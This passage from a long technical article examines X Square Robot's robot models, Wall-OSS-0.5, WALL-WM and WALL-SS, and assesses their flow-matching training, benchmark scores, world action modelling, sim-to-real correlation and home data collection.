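The flow-matching error is roughly a hundred times smaller than the token and image errors, so the two small weights bring all three to a similar scale. They don't mean that the company considers tokens and images less important.

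### How flow matching works

Flow matching lets a network learn tasks that have several right answers. Suppose half of the demonstrations pass a vase on the left and half on the right. A network that learns the average of the two will drive the arm into the vase. Flow matching instead trains the network to turn random noise into one plausible movement, so some noise samples produce a movement to the left of the vase and others a movement to the right.

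In training, the program takes a recorded action chunk A and an equally long list of random numbers ε. It picks a number τ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. The straight line from noise to movement has the direction A − ε, which researchers call the velocity. The network f receives the mixture, the value of τ, the camera images and the instruction, and it has to predict the velocity. In the standard version, its error is the average of

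‖f(A_τ, τ, o, ℓ) − (A − ε)‖²

To act, the robot starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity in small steps, ten by default. For a movement described by a single number, if the recorded movement is 4 cm and the noise is −1 cm, the velocity is the difference between them, 5, and ten steps of 0.5 cm lead from −1 to 4.

X Square Robot altered this error slightly. From any mixture, the network's prediction implies a finished movement, Â = A_τ + (1 − τ)f, and the company measures how far Â is from the recorded A. Substituting the formula for A_τ gives

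Â − A = (1 − τ) × [f − (A − ε)]

so the new error equals the old one multiplied by (1 − τ)². Mixtures with a lot of noise therefore count most. The company's reasoning is that these early steps settle the overall shape of the movement, while the later ones only tidy it up. On LIBERO, the change raised the best success rate from 90.3% to 96.5%.

### How action errors reach the backbone

The gradient of the flow-matching error passes from the action expert to the backbone through the shared attention, but its effect there is weak. After the early stage of training, it accounted for only about 5% of the change in the backbone's parameters, according to the *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report*. Action tokens give the backbone a stronger training signal because it predicts them directly, the way it learned to predict words. The gradients from the two objectives also tend to point in similar directions,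 so training on tokens makes the backbone more useful for flow matching. The robot doesn't use the tokens when it is operating.

To check whether all this was necessary, X Square Robot trained four versions for 70,000 steps each and tested them on real robots in five tasks. The scores are average task progress, which gives credit for partial completion.

| Training method | Average task progress |
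|---|---|
| All three objectives, with gradients reaching the whole network | 57.0 |
| Flow-matching gradient kept out of the backbone at first, then let in | 49.6 |
| No action tokens | 36.6 |
| Flow-matching gradient kept out of the backbone throughout | 31.9 |

Blocking a gradient that makes up about 5% of the update reduced performance by 25.1 points. This is good evidence for half of Wang Hao's argument, that a robot does better when errors in its movements can reshape how it processes images. It doesn't support the other half, that the network should start from scratch, because all four versions started with the pretrained VLM. The technical report describes them as "from scratch", but only the other parts were new.

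The experiment also makes "modular" a fairer description of some rival VLAs. According to the technical report, π0.5 is designed to block the flow-matching gradient from reaching its backbone, which helps preserve what the VLM has already learned. Action tokens still shape the backbone, so even π0.5's modules are not fully separate.

The company removed many of the delays in Wang Hao's comparison through ordinary engineering. Its engineers found that the graphics processor spent much of its time waiting for the main processor to send the next instruction. They bundled the instructions and rewrote some calculations, which made the model four times faster, enough to make about 15 predictions a second from three detailed camera images.

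### Seventeen tasks without extra training

X Square Robot then tested Wall-OSS-0.5 on real robots without fine-tuning it (training it further on a particular task). The test covered 17 tasks, with ten attempts at each.

| Task | Among the kinds of task in the training data? | Task progress |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting coloured blocks | Yes | 100 |
| Sorting fruit | Yes | 96 |
| Stacking a ring on a pole | Yes | 86 |
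| Pulling a rope tight | No | 82 |
| Putting a cup on a plate | Yes | 64 |
| Pouring beans | No | 60 |
| Putting toys in a basket | No | 58 |
| Pressing a light switch | Yes | 55 |
| Putting number cards in order | Yes | 54 |
| Arranging flowers | Yes | 51 |
| Sorting packages | Yes | 48.5 |
| Wiping a table | No | 38 |
| Putting the lid on a pot | No | 30 |
| Shredding paper | Yes | 18 |
| Folding towels | Yes | 10 |
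| Setting a table | Yes | 9 |
| Plugging in a charger | Yes | 9 |

The average is 51.1. The company calls the whole test zero-shot, but 12 of the 17 tasks resemble tasks in the training data, so for those the term means only that the model had no extra training. The other five are a better test of whether the model can do something new. They averaged 53.6, slightly more than the familiar tasks, although they may have been easier. According to the technical report, other recordings in the training data may contain related skills.

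The low scores matter most for a home robot, because folding towels, setting a table and wiping it are ordinary housework. The model scored 10, 9 and 38 on these tasks. The towel task involves two towels, and picking up one of them earns 1 point out of 10, so a robot that did only that in every trial would score 10. The switch task awards 3 points for reaching the switch, 4 for pressing it and 3 for pulling the arm back. If the scorers gave the last 3 points regardless of the press, a robot that reached the switch and pulled back without touching it could have scored 60, more than Wall-OSS-0.5 did.

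With ten attempts per task, luck can also change the scores a lot. The company tested the model at several stages of training, and the score for sorting packages fell from 68.75 to 48.5 between the last two. The score for pouring beans went from 50 to 19, then to 13, and back up to 50 and 60. The rise in the average score, from 25.5 early in training to 51.1 at the end, is more reliable than any single score.

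### Completion and task progress

In its June release, X Square Robot described these results as "over 80% autonomous completion on four of 17 real-robot tasks". The four tasks must be blocks, fruit, the ring and the rope. But the technical report scores them by task progress. It defines success rate separately, as the share of attempts in which the robot finished every step.

In the rope task, the score can be much higher than the completion rate. The robot earns 8 points out of 10 for bringing both hands to the rope and grasping it, and the last 2 for pulling it tight. If it held the rope in all ten attempts but never tightened it, it would score 80. The actual score of 82 could therefore mean that the robot tightened the rope only once in ten attempts, or that it completed the task eight times. Only the perfect score for block sorting proves that the robot completed the task every time.

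### The comparison with π0.5

For a second test, X Square Robot fine-tuned Wall-OSS-0.5 and two rivals on 15 tasks, using about 500 demonstrations per task. The rivals were π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence, and DreamZero, a world action model.

| Model | 10 handling tasks | 5 reasoning tasks | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-OSS-0.5 | 61.1 | 59.3 | 60.5 |
| π0.5 | 35.0 | 58.9 | 43.0 |
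| DreamZero | 33.7 | 32.7 | 33.4 |

The company gives its lead over π0.5 as 17.5%. This figure is in percentage points, because 60.5 − 43.0 = 17.5. In relative terms, Wall-OSS-0.5 scored about 41% higher than π0.5, so for once the publicity understates the result. (A relative lead of 17.5% would have meant a score of only 50.5.)

Almost all of Wall-OSS-0.5's lead over π0.5 came from handling objects. It scored 52 to π0.5's 7 at sorting items into drawers, and 80 to 43 at putting a spoon in a bowl. On the reasoning tasks, such as finding earphones in a pile of clutter, the two models scored almost the same. π0.5 did better at placing a pair of glasses on a rack, scoring 87 to Wall-OSS-0.5's 66.

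The comparison is reasonably fair because all three models were fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, but some of Wall-OSS-0.5's lead may come from earlier training on similar tasks and robots. About 60% of the robot recordings in each round of that training came from X Square Robot's own collection, which included at least one of the tested tasks, stacking the ring. An outside laboratory could test for this effect by repeating the comparison on a robot that none of the three models had controlled before.

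### The cost of starting from a VLM

Wall-OSS-0.5 also provides some support for Wang Qian's view that building on an existing VLM is a mistake. Training on robot data weakened some of the VLM's earlier abilities. Its score on RealWorldQA, a test of questions about everyday photographs, fell from 59.2% to 44.2%. Scores rose on tests closer to the robot's work, for example from 9.0% to 30.8% at pointing to objects in the robot's camera images. The company considers this a reasonable trade-off for a model meant to move things.

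NEO-VLA lost far more than that when Fan and colleagues trained it further on robot movements alone. It could no longer produce valid text, and its success rate in simulated scenes with unfamiliar clutter and lighting was 10.7%. When they mixed in ordinary questions about images, the success rate was 69.4% and the model kept nearly all of its earlier understanding. So learning about language, images and movement together does help. But the model had already learned to understand images and text before this joint training, so the experiment doesn't show that a robot model should learn everything together from the start.

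### Starting from random parameters

Several groups have tested the opposite choice directly. In *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026), Lin, Huang and colleagues trained the same robot model twice on the same demonstrations, once from a pretrained VLM and once from random parameters. They tested both in three simulated environments:

| Simulated test | From random parameters | From a pretrained VLM |
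|---|---|---|
| Long tabletop tasks (LIBERO-10) | 66.6% | 92.4% |
| Picking up and stacking objects (SimplerBridge) | 19.4% | 45.8% |
| Household tasks with a humanoid (RoboCasa) | 20.3% | 49.5% |

A more powerful action part narrowed the gaps on the last two tests to about 22 percentage points. In a similar experiment with three VLMs in *VLM4VLA* (2026), success on the picking and stacking tasks fell by 29 to 41 points without pretraining. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports that models that started from random parameters did substantially worse on every benchmark, even when all the benchmarks shared one training recipe.

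These results don't quite test Wall-B's design, though they look bad for it. The models that started from random parameters learned only from robot demonstrations, without the huge collections of images and text used to train the VLMs. X Square Robot says its joint training includes images and language. The experiments show that a robot model needs the knowledge VLMs get from such data, but not whether it should learn this before it learns to move or at the same time.

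The best evidence for learning everything at the same time comes from outside robotics. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford trained models to process text, understand images and generate images. Each model trained on 1 trillion tokens (small pieces of text or image). Some learned from text and images together from the start, while others trained only on text for up to the first 800 billion tokens. The later a model started training on images, the worse most of its visual abilities were.

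That experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Images made up half of the data once they were introduced, so the model given them from the start trained on 500 billion image tokens, while the one given them last trained on only 100 billion. A second experiment avoids this problem by giving every model the same mixture of data. Some models learned the three skills together, and others learned them one at a time, in each of the six possible orders. Learning them together gave better visual results than any of the orders. Repeating some of the earlier material helped the other models a little, but learning together still worked better. Teaching images before language, the order in which babies learn, had no special advantage.

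The researchers also found a likely cause, which they call "vision laziness". After a long period of training on text alone, a model paid less attention to the image and relied more on what the words made likely. A robot with this problem might reach for where a cup usually stands instead of where it is.

This supports the idea behind the World Unified Model, but none of these models controlled a robot. Their standard version also processed images with a pretrained vision encoder that stayed fixed during training, so even the models that learned everything together did not learn vision from scratch.

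LingBot-VA 2.0, a July 2026 robot model from the company Robbyant, comes closer. Its core network learned video and movement together, starting from random parameters. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* that adapting an existing video generator relies on scarce robot data and may erode what the generator had learned. Their model can learn a new task from 10 to 15 demonstrations, and it outperformed both π0.5 and its own predecessor. But it differs from them in several ways, including how it represents images and how it plans, so the results don't isolate the effect of starting from scratch. It still depends on a pretrained language model to process instructions and a pretrained VLM to divide long jobs into steps.

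### A fair test

To show that joint training from scratch is better, researchers would need to train two networks with the same architecture on the same text, images, sound, touch data and robot recordings, using the same total computation. One network would learn from text and images first and from robot data later, while the other would learn from everything together. Both would then do the same chores with the same robot in homes that were not in the training data. The test would need many more than ten attempts per chore, because reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 50% one takes roughly 400 attempts per network. Each design would also need several training runs, since a single run could do unusually well by chance.

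No such comparison appears to exist for a robot, and X Square Robot has not published one for Wall-B. The company could start by training a VLA of the same size as Wall-B on the same household recordings and releasing both models' scores.

Even if joint training won a fair scientific test, it might not be the better choice for a business. Such a test would count the computation used to pretrain the VLM, but a company can download a pretrained VLM such as Qwen2.5-VL for free. If it trains from scratch, it has to pay for that training again. To be worth choosing, joint training would have to beat a VLA that started from the free model and had the same budget for further training.

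## Predicting what will happen before the robot acts

Physical prediction means using a robot's current sensor data to work out how the things around it are about to move. At the launch, X Square Robot gave the example of a plate half over a table's edge, and said Wall-B could keep it from falling. 环球网 lists gravity, inertia, friction and speed among the things the model predicts, but not collisions, such as a plate hitting the floor.

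### Three abilities and one plate

The claim combines three abilities, and a robot may have some without the others. Write o for what the cameras show now, o′ for what they will show later, a for a movement, and p(o′ | o) for the probability of o′ given o:

- **Forecasting images** means predicting how the scene will look next, p(o′ | o).
- **Forecasting effects** means predicting how the scene will look if the robot makes a particular movement, p(o′ | o, a).
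- **Choosing** means comparing the forecast effects of several movements and making the best one.

Suppose the plate is 26 cm wide and 12 cm of it sticks out. Its centre of gravity is 1 cm inside the edge of the table, so it stays where it is. A model could predict this correctly by copying the current image, without having learned anything about gravity. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with LingBot-VA 2.0. Neighbouring stretches of video look so alike that a model trained to predict only the next one can do well by copying, so they trained theirs to predict several stretches ahead.

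Forecasting the effects of an action is harder to fake, because the model has to produce different futures from the same starting image. If the robot nudges the plate 2 cm outwards while wiping the table, the plate's centre of gravity passes the edge and it tips over, but if the robot pushes the plate 5 cm inwards, it stays on the table.

To choose between possible movements, the robot also needs a score V for how good each outcome is. It then picks the movement a with the highest average V(o′). The laws of physics don't determine that score, so someone has to teach the robot which outcomes people prefer, such as a whole plate rather than a smashed one.

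A robot could push the plate back to safety without predicting that it would fall. A VLA trained on recordings of people moving plates away from table edges might do it by copying them. A harder test would use a 500 g plate whose centre of gravity is 2 cm beyond the edge, with a 200 g potato on it, 6 cm inside the edge. The potato holds the plate down, because 200 × 6 is more than 500 × 2. If the robot is asked for the potato and simply picks it up, as people do in most recordings, the plate falls. A robot that forecast the effect would hold the plate or push it inwards first. 环球网 gives the plate only as an example and doesn't report a demonstration.

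### The same physics in every home

X Square Robot says that Wall-B needs no retraining for a new home. The laws of physics are indeed the same everywhere, but using them takes numbers that differ from one kitchen to the next. The force needed to start a plate sliding is roughly

F = μmg

where m is the plate's mass, g is the strength of gravity and μ describes how much the two surfaces grip each other. For a 500 g plate, F is about 1 newton if μ is 0.2, as it might be on a varnished table, and about 2.5 newtons if μ is 0.5, as it might be on a tablecloth. A push that barely moves the plate on the cloth would send it shooting across the varnish. The robot has to estimate μ from how the surface looks, or give the plate a gentle trial push.

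Knowledge of physics could reduce how much retraining a robot needs in a new home, but the robot would still need measurements taken there. It also can't learn from physics alone where a family keeps its slippers or whether the cat is about to jump onto the table.

### World action models

A world action model predicts both how the scene will change and which movements the robot should make. Most start from a pretrained video generator, much as VLAs start from VLMs. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* explains why a video generator may have less left to learn than a VLM. A VLM has learned to connect words with images, but it must learn from scarce robot recordings how to turn an instruction into a physical change. A video generator has already learned from captioned clips how a scene changes when hands reach and tools move.

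Some models generate a video of the finished job and then work out which movements would produce it. Others generate the video and the movements together. A few learn to predict video during training but skip that step when the robot is working, to save time.

None of these designs necessarily involves choosing between possible futures. A typical world action model generates one future, in which the job goes well, and movements to match. Cortex 2.0, from the robotics company Sereact, instead generates several possible futures, scores each for progress, risk and efficiency, and acts on the best. This is much closer to what a robot would need to rescue a plate by thinking ahead.

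The idea predates the excitement about it. A model called UniPi generated video plans for robots in 2023, but this required training a video generator from scratch. NVIDIA estimates that the training took about 167 × 10²¹ calculations, which it equates to roughly 156,000 hours on one of its H100 processors. By 2026, researchers could download strong video generators such as Wan and adapt them. Adapting the one behind DreamZero, NVIDIA's own world action model, took about 9 × 10²¹ calculations. Robot models had also become better at predicting whole action chunks, and progress with VLAs had slowed.

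Benchmark results also supported this approach. In April 2026, DreamZero was rated 1,750 on RoboArena, which tests models on real robots in several places, and π0.5 was rated 1,622. If the ratings work as they do in chess, DreamZero would win about 68% of direct comparisons. But π0.5 beat DreamZero in X Square Robot's own 15-task test of Wall-OSS-0.5, so which model does better depends on the robot and the tasks.

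World action models are also slow. NVIDIA reports that two common designs that generate video while the robot works take 590 to 800 milliseconds per action chunk, compared with about 190 for π0.5.

### WALL-WM's events

X Square Robot described its own world action model, WALL-WM, in a paper dated 1 June 2026. The model's main new idea is to cut recordings into events, such as reaching, grasping or lifting, instead of fixed-length chunks. An event starts and ends when the robot's behaviour changes.

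The company first has every recording captioned at four levels of detail. One recording, of a robot moving clothes from a sofa to a laundry basket, has a single caption for the whole task, 10 for its stages, 42 for actions and 109 for the shortest segments. An event then becomes a training example, from which the model learns

p(V, a | V₀, s, c)

Here V₀ is the current image from each camera, s is the state of the robot's arms and grippers, and c is the caption of the event. The model has to predict the video until the event ends (V) and the robot's movements in that time (a).

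Cutting at events lets each caption match what its clip shows. "Clear the table" poorly describes any single second of the task, which might show a hand reaching for a cup or letting go of a fork. "Grasp the cup" describes a video of a grasp well, and video generators already learn from captioned clips of that kind.

The network has two stacks of layers, or towers. The video tower starts with Wan's parameters, and X Square Robot trains it further on events. The company then freezes it and trains a new action tower from random parameters. Each layer of the action tower reads from the matching layer of the video tower, and both towers use flow matching to turn noise into their predictions. When the robot is working, the video tower doesn't have to finish its video, because the action tower reads the video tower's internal numbers at one intermediate stage, while the picture is still noisy.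 The company says this and other shortcuts let the model run ten times a second.

In WALL-WM, information flows only from video to action, so the video forecast depends on the caption and never on the exact movements. A user can ask for a video of a hand pushing a plate towards the wall, but can't enter a particular 2 cm nudge to find out whether the plate would fall.

### One chore in two modes

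WALL-WM can run in two ways. Suppose a robot takes six seconds to put a plate in a rack: 1.2 to reach the plate, 0.6 to grasp it, 2.4 to lift and carry it, 1.3 to lower it into a slot, and 0.5 to let go and withdraw.

In event mode, a VLM, a person or another program describes the next event, for example "the right hand grasps the plate". WALL-WM predicts the whole event and the robot carries it out. The cameras then take new images, and the VLM describes the next event. The chore takes five of these rounds.

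In unified mode, the model predicts chunks of fixed length. With one-second chunks, putting a plate in the rack takes six, and the second covers the last 0.2 seconds of reaching, the whole grasp and the first 0.2 seconds of lifting. The instruction "put the plate in the rack" doesn't specify which part of the job comes next, so the model also receives recent images. A planner can add a short instruction for each chunk. Or a VLM can supply its reasoning as a compact set of numbers, which it computes in parallel instead of writing out word by word. X Square Robot calls this Staircase Decoding.

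Event mode gives the robot clearer instructions but makes it wait longer between images. If the plate slips out of its grip half a second into the carry, the robot continues the motion for another 1.9 seconds before it takes new images. In unified mode, the delay would be at most a second. *WALL-WM* still recommends fixed chunks for some purposes, since they may reach good results sooner when a robot has only a few tasks and always receives the same instructions.

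### WALL-WM on real robots

X Square Robot tested WALL-WM on a pair of table-mounted arms in 18 tasks, divided into four groups. The scores are average task progress out of 100.

| Group of tasks | WALL-WM, event mode | WALL-WM without event training | π0.5 | DreamZero | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary handling (7) | 75.9 | 63.0 | 55.6 | 40.0 | 29.7 |
| Reasoning (5) | 71.6 | 59.5 | 56.4 | 32.7 | 31.6 |
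| Fine handling (2) | 32.0 | 31.3 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 24.0 |
| Cluttered table (4) | 53.8 | 18.5 | 24.0 | 28.5 | not tested |

The paper doesn't report how many attempts each score is based on, so readers can't calculate how much of a small difference is luck. The 0.7 gap in fine handling could easily be luck. The lead on the cluttered table is much larger, and that test is the most like a home because several objects stay on the table while instructions come in random order.

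WALL-WM's scores varied widely by task. It scored 92 at putting coloured blocks in place but 34 at pouring water from a bottle into a cup. On the pouring task, a robot that moved the cup and picked up the bottle but never poured would score 40. π0.5 was far better at matching pairs of objects, scoring 77 to WALL-WM's 36.

*WALL-WM* acknowledges that the tests favoured the company's model, which had trained on a lot of data from the same family of robots. The company also couldn't tune the rival models as thoroughly as their makers could. On the reasoning tasks, WALL-WM had another advantage because a separate vision-language model with about 9 billion parameters turned each instruction into descriptions of the next event.

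X Square Robot also tested a pretrained version of the model with fixed chunks and without the part that compares views from different cameras. It scored 32.6 on the reasoning tasks and 22.0 on the cluttered table, less than half of what event mode scored on each. This suggests that the events matter, but the company made both changes at once, so either could be responsible for the lower scores. This version also did much worse on the reasoning tasks than the one without event training, so pretraining alone did not guarantee a better score.

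The experiments also don't show that physical prediction improved the robot's performance. To test this, the company would have to train the same network on the same recordings without video prediction. NVIDIA mentions related evidence from two other models, DreamZero and Fast-WAM, which performed best when they continued training on video prediction while learning to move. Yet Fast-WAM generates no video while the robot is working, and it nearly matched LingBot-VA in simulation. If that holds on real robots, the benefit comes mostly from training on prediction, and the robot doesn't need to generate video before each movement.

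WALL-WM doesn't test training from scratch either, because its video tower starts from Wan. The paper defends building on an existing video generator, which Wang Qian had called a mistake, by arguing that such generators have learned from a far broader range of video than the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues are closer to Wang Qian's position. They argue that generators made for digital content learn to preserve how things look, and so learn little about how actions change the world.

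### Plausible video and wrong physics

The main objection to learning physics from video is that a video can look convincing and still be physically wrong. Training mostly rewards a model for matching the recorded images, and a decisive physical detail may occupy very little of an image. If a gripper misses a glass by a gap 3 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall, the gap takes up 60 of the 307,200 pixels in a 640 × 480 image, or 0.02%. A model could close the gap and show the glass rising with the gripper while barely increasing its average error.

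In one test, NVIDIA gave Google's video generator Veo 3.1 a photograph of a robot arm beside a toaster and asked for a video of the arm pushing down the lever and then picking up an orange. The movements were smooth and came in the right order, but the lever didn't go all the way down, and at times the arm seemed to be pulling it up. The two-fingered gripper also turned into a hand with four fingers. This was a single attempt by a model with no special training in robotics, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

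X Square Robot measured the problem on a larger scale in video tests. WALL-WM and two versions of Wan generated videos for 200 tasks like those in WALL-WM's training data and 50 less familiar ones. Higher scores are better.

| Measure | Wan2.1 (1.3 billion parameters) | Wan2.2 (5 billion) | WALL-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality | 0.577 | 0.527 | 0.503 |
| Quality of interaction between objects | 0.219 | 0.226 | 0.434 |
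| Following the instruction | 0.308 | 0.298 | 0.391 |
| Accuracy of the path of movement | 0.214 | 0.223 | 0.234 |

The model with the best-looking images was the worst at interactions, as the objection predicts. The table also shows that training on robot recordings nearly doubled the interaction score, which begins to answer the objection. Some improvement was to be expected, because the two Wan models had no such training. Path accuracy, which matters a great deal for a robot, hardly changed.

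The second part of the reply is that a robot can correct its forecast while it moves. LingBot-VA 2.0 predicts the next stretch of video during the robot's current movement, basing each prediction on the latest camera images. If the hand drifts a centimetre off course, the next images show the error and the model can adjust.

This works for a drifting hand but not for a falling plate. From a table 75 cm high, a plate reaches the floor in

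√(2 × 0.75 / 9.8) ≈ 0.39 seconds

A world action model that needs 590 milliseconds to produce its next action chunk would still be calculating when the plate broke. WALL-WM makes ten predictions a second, but even that would leave the arm less than 0.3 seconds to reach the plate. To prevent the fall, the robot has to make the right prediction before it touches anything, and it can't count on a later image to correct a mistake.

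### Testing a robot inside a forecast

Researchers can also use forecasts to test a robot's controller. Testing on real robots is slow, so they let the controller act in a world that a model predicts. That model must forecast the effects of particular movements, which WALL-WM can't do. X Square Robot's paper *WALL-SS* (August 2026) presents a model that can make these forecasts.

The test starts with real camera images of a scene, such as a table. The controller under test receives them and outputs an action chunk, which is a short sequence of movements. No robot carries out the movements. Instead, WALL-SS generates the images that the cameras would record if one did, and the controller responds to those. Each generated image is the basis for the next, so small errors build up. To limit this, WALL-SS keeps recent images in memory in fine detail and older ones in coarser form, along with the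 movements that led to them. It can continue for about a minute.

A model used to test controllers has to be good at predicting failure. Most recordings for training robots show success, because operators keep the attempts that worked. If nearly every closing gripper in the data goes on to lift something, a model may learn that closing the gripper is enough. X Square Robot calls the result a "magnet-like grasp", in which an object jumps across a visible gap into the gripper, so a controller that misses the cups it reaches for would still pass the test.

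The company addresses this by adding recordings of failures. In one method, after the robot makes a mistake, the operator returns it to roughly its position just before the mistake and carries out the movement correctly. The two recordings begin almost alike but end differently. Since the scene and the instruction can't account for the difference, the model has to learn what the movements did. The starting points don't match perfectly, because an object that has slipped rarely returns to exactly the same place.

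X Square Robot ran the same controllers in WALL-SS and in reality, in more than 600 matched runs. It reports that task outcomes were similar and that WALL-SS ranked the controllers consistently. This is the best reply to the objection about plausible video because it checks forecasts against what happened rather than against what looks right. Other researchers have had similar results. *WorldGym* (2025) found that success rates inside a video model correlated highly with real ones, and *GigaWorld-1* found that staying consistent over a long run and responding properly to the robot's commands matter more for such tests than short-term visual realism. Like WALL-WM, WALL-SS started from a pretrained video generator, in this case InfinityStar.

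X2Real, which X Square Robot added to its list of tools in October 2026, is a physics simulator, an older approach than learning from video how objects move. It calculates their motion from equations. Robohub's *interactive world simulator for robot policy training and evaluation* points out that engineers often have to specify the shape, friction and softness of objects by hand for such simulators, and the result may still differ a lot from reality. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company adjusted the simulator's appearance and physics to match its real robots. X2Real has 44 tasks, varies the conditions, and keeps its training material strictly separate from its tests so that a controller can't do well by memorising them. The company reports a correlation of 0.84 between scores in the simulator and on real robots.

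### What a correlation of 0.84 guarantees

A linear correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is 1 if they follow a rising line perfectly and 0 if there is no linear trend. A correlation of 0.84 means that a straight line based on the simulated scores accounts for about 71% (0.84 squared) of the variation in the real ones. The simulated scores are therefore very useful for choosing which of many controllers to try first on a real robot.

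A correlation of 0.84 means that controllers that score higher in simulation tend to score higher on real robots. It doesn't mean that a robot succeeds 84% of the time, or that a controller that scores 80% in the simulator will score 80% in a kitchen. If three controllers score 60%, 70% and 80% in simulation and 20%, 40% and 60% on real robots, the correlation is a perfect 1, yet the simulator overstates every score by at least 20 points. Runway's *accelerating robot policy evaluation* compares the company's video model with more than 16,000 human evaluations of eight controllers, and claims only that the model can rank controllers, not that it can predict how often they succeed.

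Even the simulator's rankings are imperfect. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.84 means the simulator ranks two randomly chosen controllers correctly about 82% of the time. It does worse when the two are similar in quality, such as this month's version and last month's.

The figure also depends on what the company correlated. If each data point is a controller, 0.84 describes how well the simulator ranks controllers, but if each is a task, a high correlation may only show that threading a needle is harder than picking up a block both in simulation and in reality. The figure applies to the robots, tasks and controllers compared, so a new kind of home would need new measurements. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* reports a strong correlation in more than 1,500 paired tests using SIMPLER, an earlier simulated benchmark. But *A Practical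 Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers still haven't widely adopted simulators as reliable substitutes for real tests.

Rare accidents are even harder to detect this way. A controller that breaks one plate in 200 has a success rate only half a percentage point lower than one that never breaks any, and a simulator with a correlation of 0.84 can't reliably detect such a small difference. A family that used the first controller to put away 20 plates a day would lose one about every ten days.

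## Learning from data gathered in homes

Real homes produce new accidents every day, including ones that nobody thought to put in a simulator. Wang Qian argues that robots can improve only by entering real households, according to *Chinese Robot Startup Tackles Complexities of Household Chores*. His company claims that recordings from real, untidied homes train better models. It also claims that Wall-B learns on the spot, by trying again after a failure and writing any success into its own parameters, with no engineer involved. Even if robots learned nothing during a visit, the recordings could still be valuable because the company could use them to train the next version of the model.

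### Why home recordings might be valuable

The argument for gathering data in homes starts from a shortage of robot training data. *A Survey of Datasets Collection and Processing for Embodied Intelligence* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers of language models could start from text already on the internet, but robot developers can't. Zhou Mingcai, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told 科技日报, a science newspaper, that a robot needs continuous readings of joint forces, hand position and touch, which come only from physical contact.

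Homes also differ, so robots deployed in many of them collect the missing data on those differences, which improves the robots. Bamboo Works' *X Square Robot's new model tackles home-based robot challenges* contrasts Wall-B's training data, which comes from lived-in homes, with the synthetic or carefully selected data that many other developers use.

Variety does make recordings more valuable. A thousand recordings from one kitchen resemble each other, so the last few hundred add little. Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If n homes supply m recordings each, and ρ measures how alike the recordings from one home are (from 0 for no special resemblance to 1 for identical), the collection is worth about

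n × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent recordings. If ρ is 0.1, then 10,000 recordings from 200 homes are worth about 1,700 independent ones, while 10,000 from ten mock-up rooms are worth only about 100. The formula is for estimating averages, and training a network is more complicated, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

But companies can record that variety without a robot. Sunday, a rival robot company, has distributed more than 1,000 sensor gloves to over 500 households, according to Sacra's *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba*, and Figure has a partnership to collect first-person video from 100,000 homes. *ACE-Data-0* describes equipment for recording people's movements in real homes. X Square Robot may have used similar methods. When it said Wall-B's training data came from more than 100 households, it also said its robots had cleaned in just over 50, so some of the data probably came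 from elsewhere.

Only a working robot can record its own mistakes. A person collecting data with a glove rarely knocks over a cup the way a robot does, so a model trained only on data from people has few examples of recovery to learn from. In the interview with 赵, Wang Hao ranked real-world data in four layers, from bottom to top: plain video, recordings from handheld or wearable devices, recordings from robots, and data from robots that try things for themselves and get help from people. Data in the higher layers is harder to collect but can be easier to learn from. The best argument for deployment is therefore that it shows how robots fail in homes, since there are cheaper ways to find out what homes look like.

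A direct test would be to train one copy of the model on recordings from homes and another on the same number of hours from a data factory, then try both in unfamiliar homes. X Square Robot is well placed to do this because it has run its own data factory since early 2024. No entry in its list of models and tools describes such a comparison for Wall-B.

### How many hours homes can supply

Robots in homes collect data slowly. Two hundred visits of three hours each would yield at most 600 hours, and less if the robot spent part of the time waiting. A robot that stayed with a family for a month and worked eight hours a day would record 240 hours. Wall-B's 100 households could therefore mean 300 hours of recordings if each had one three-hour visit, or 24,000 if each had a robot for a month.

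The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre, where people control robots remotely to produce training data, can record 600 hours a day. 科技日报 reports that it had accumulated 40,000 hours. Scale AI, an American data company, collected more than 100,000 hours of robotics data within a year, according to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. *机器人进家庭* (温沐夏, 2026) describes a common industry view that a breakthrough will take 10 million to 100 million hours of real-world data.

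| Amount of data | Hours | Month-long stays needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| The Beijing centre's stock | 40,000 | about 170 |
| Scale AI's collection in one year | 100,000 | about 420 |
| Low industry estimate of the amount needed | 10 million | about 42,000 |
| High industry estimate | 100 million | about 420,000 |

Gan Ruyi, a partner at X Square Robot who leads its work on algorithms, told 温沐夏 that he doesn't believe enough data will guarantee a breakthrough. He thinks it matters more where the data comes from, which tasks it covers, whether the movements match the images and words, and whether it includes real failures and surprises. If the model is poorly designed or the data is poorly mixed, he said, collecting more only amplifies the noise. His view is sensible, but it also suits the company's interests, because its home robots supply so few hours of data.

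Even a small amount of home data could be useful. A robot that fails five times an hour would fail 3,000 times in 600 hours, each time in a setting nobody had staged. The company could use those failures to decide which skills to work on, even if it then collected most of the recordings for those skills somewhere cheaper.

### XRZero-G0

X Square Robot has developed one such cheaper method. *XRZero-G0* (Wang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes equipment that records demonstrations without a robot present. The paper is dated 15 April, six days before the Wall-B launch, and the company added the system to its public list in June.

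The wearer puts on a virtual-reality headset and a backpack computer, and holds a gripper in each hand. A controller fixed to each gripper lets the headset track the gripper's position to within 4 mm. Cameras on the headset and both wrists film the work at 30 frames a second. The wearer squeezes one type of gripper shut for quick grasps, and moves the other type directly with the fingers for finer work. The company sets the grippers as far apart as the robot's arms.

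People work faster this way than when they teleoperate a robot by moving a second pair of arms by hand. Simple tasks took an average of 15 seconds instead of 35, and hard ones took 70 instead of 120.

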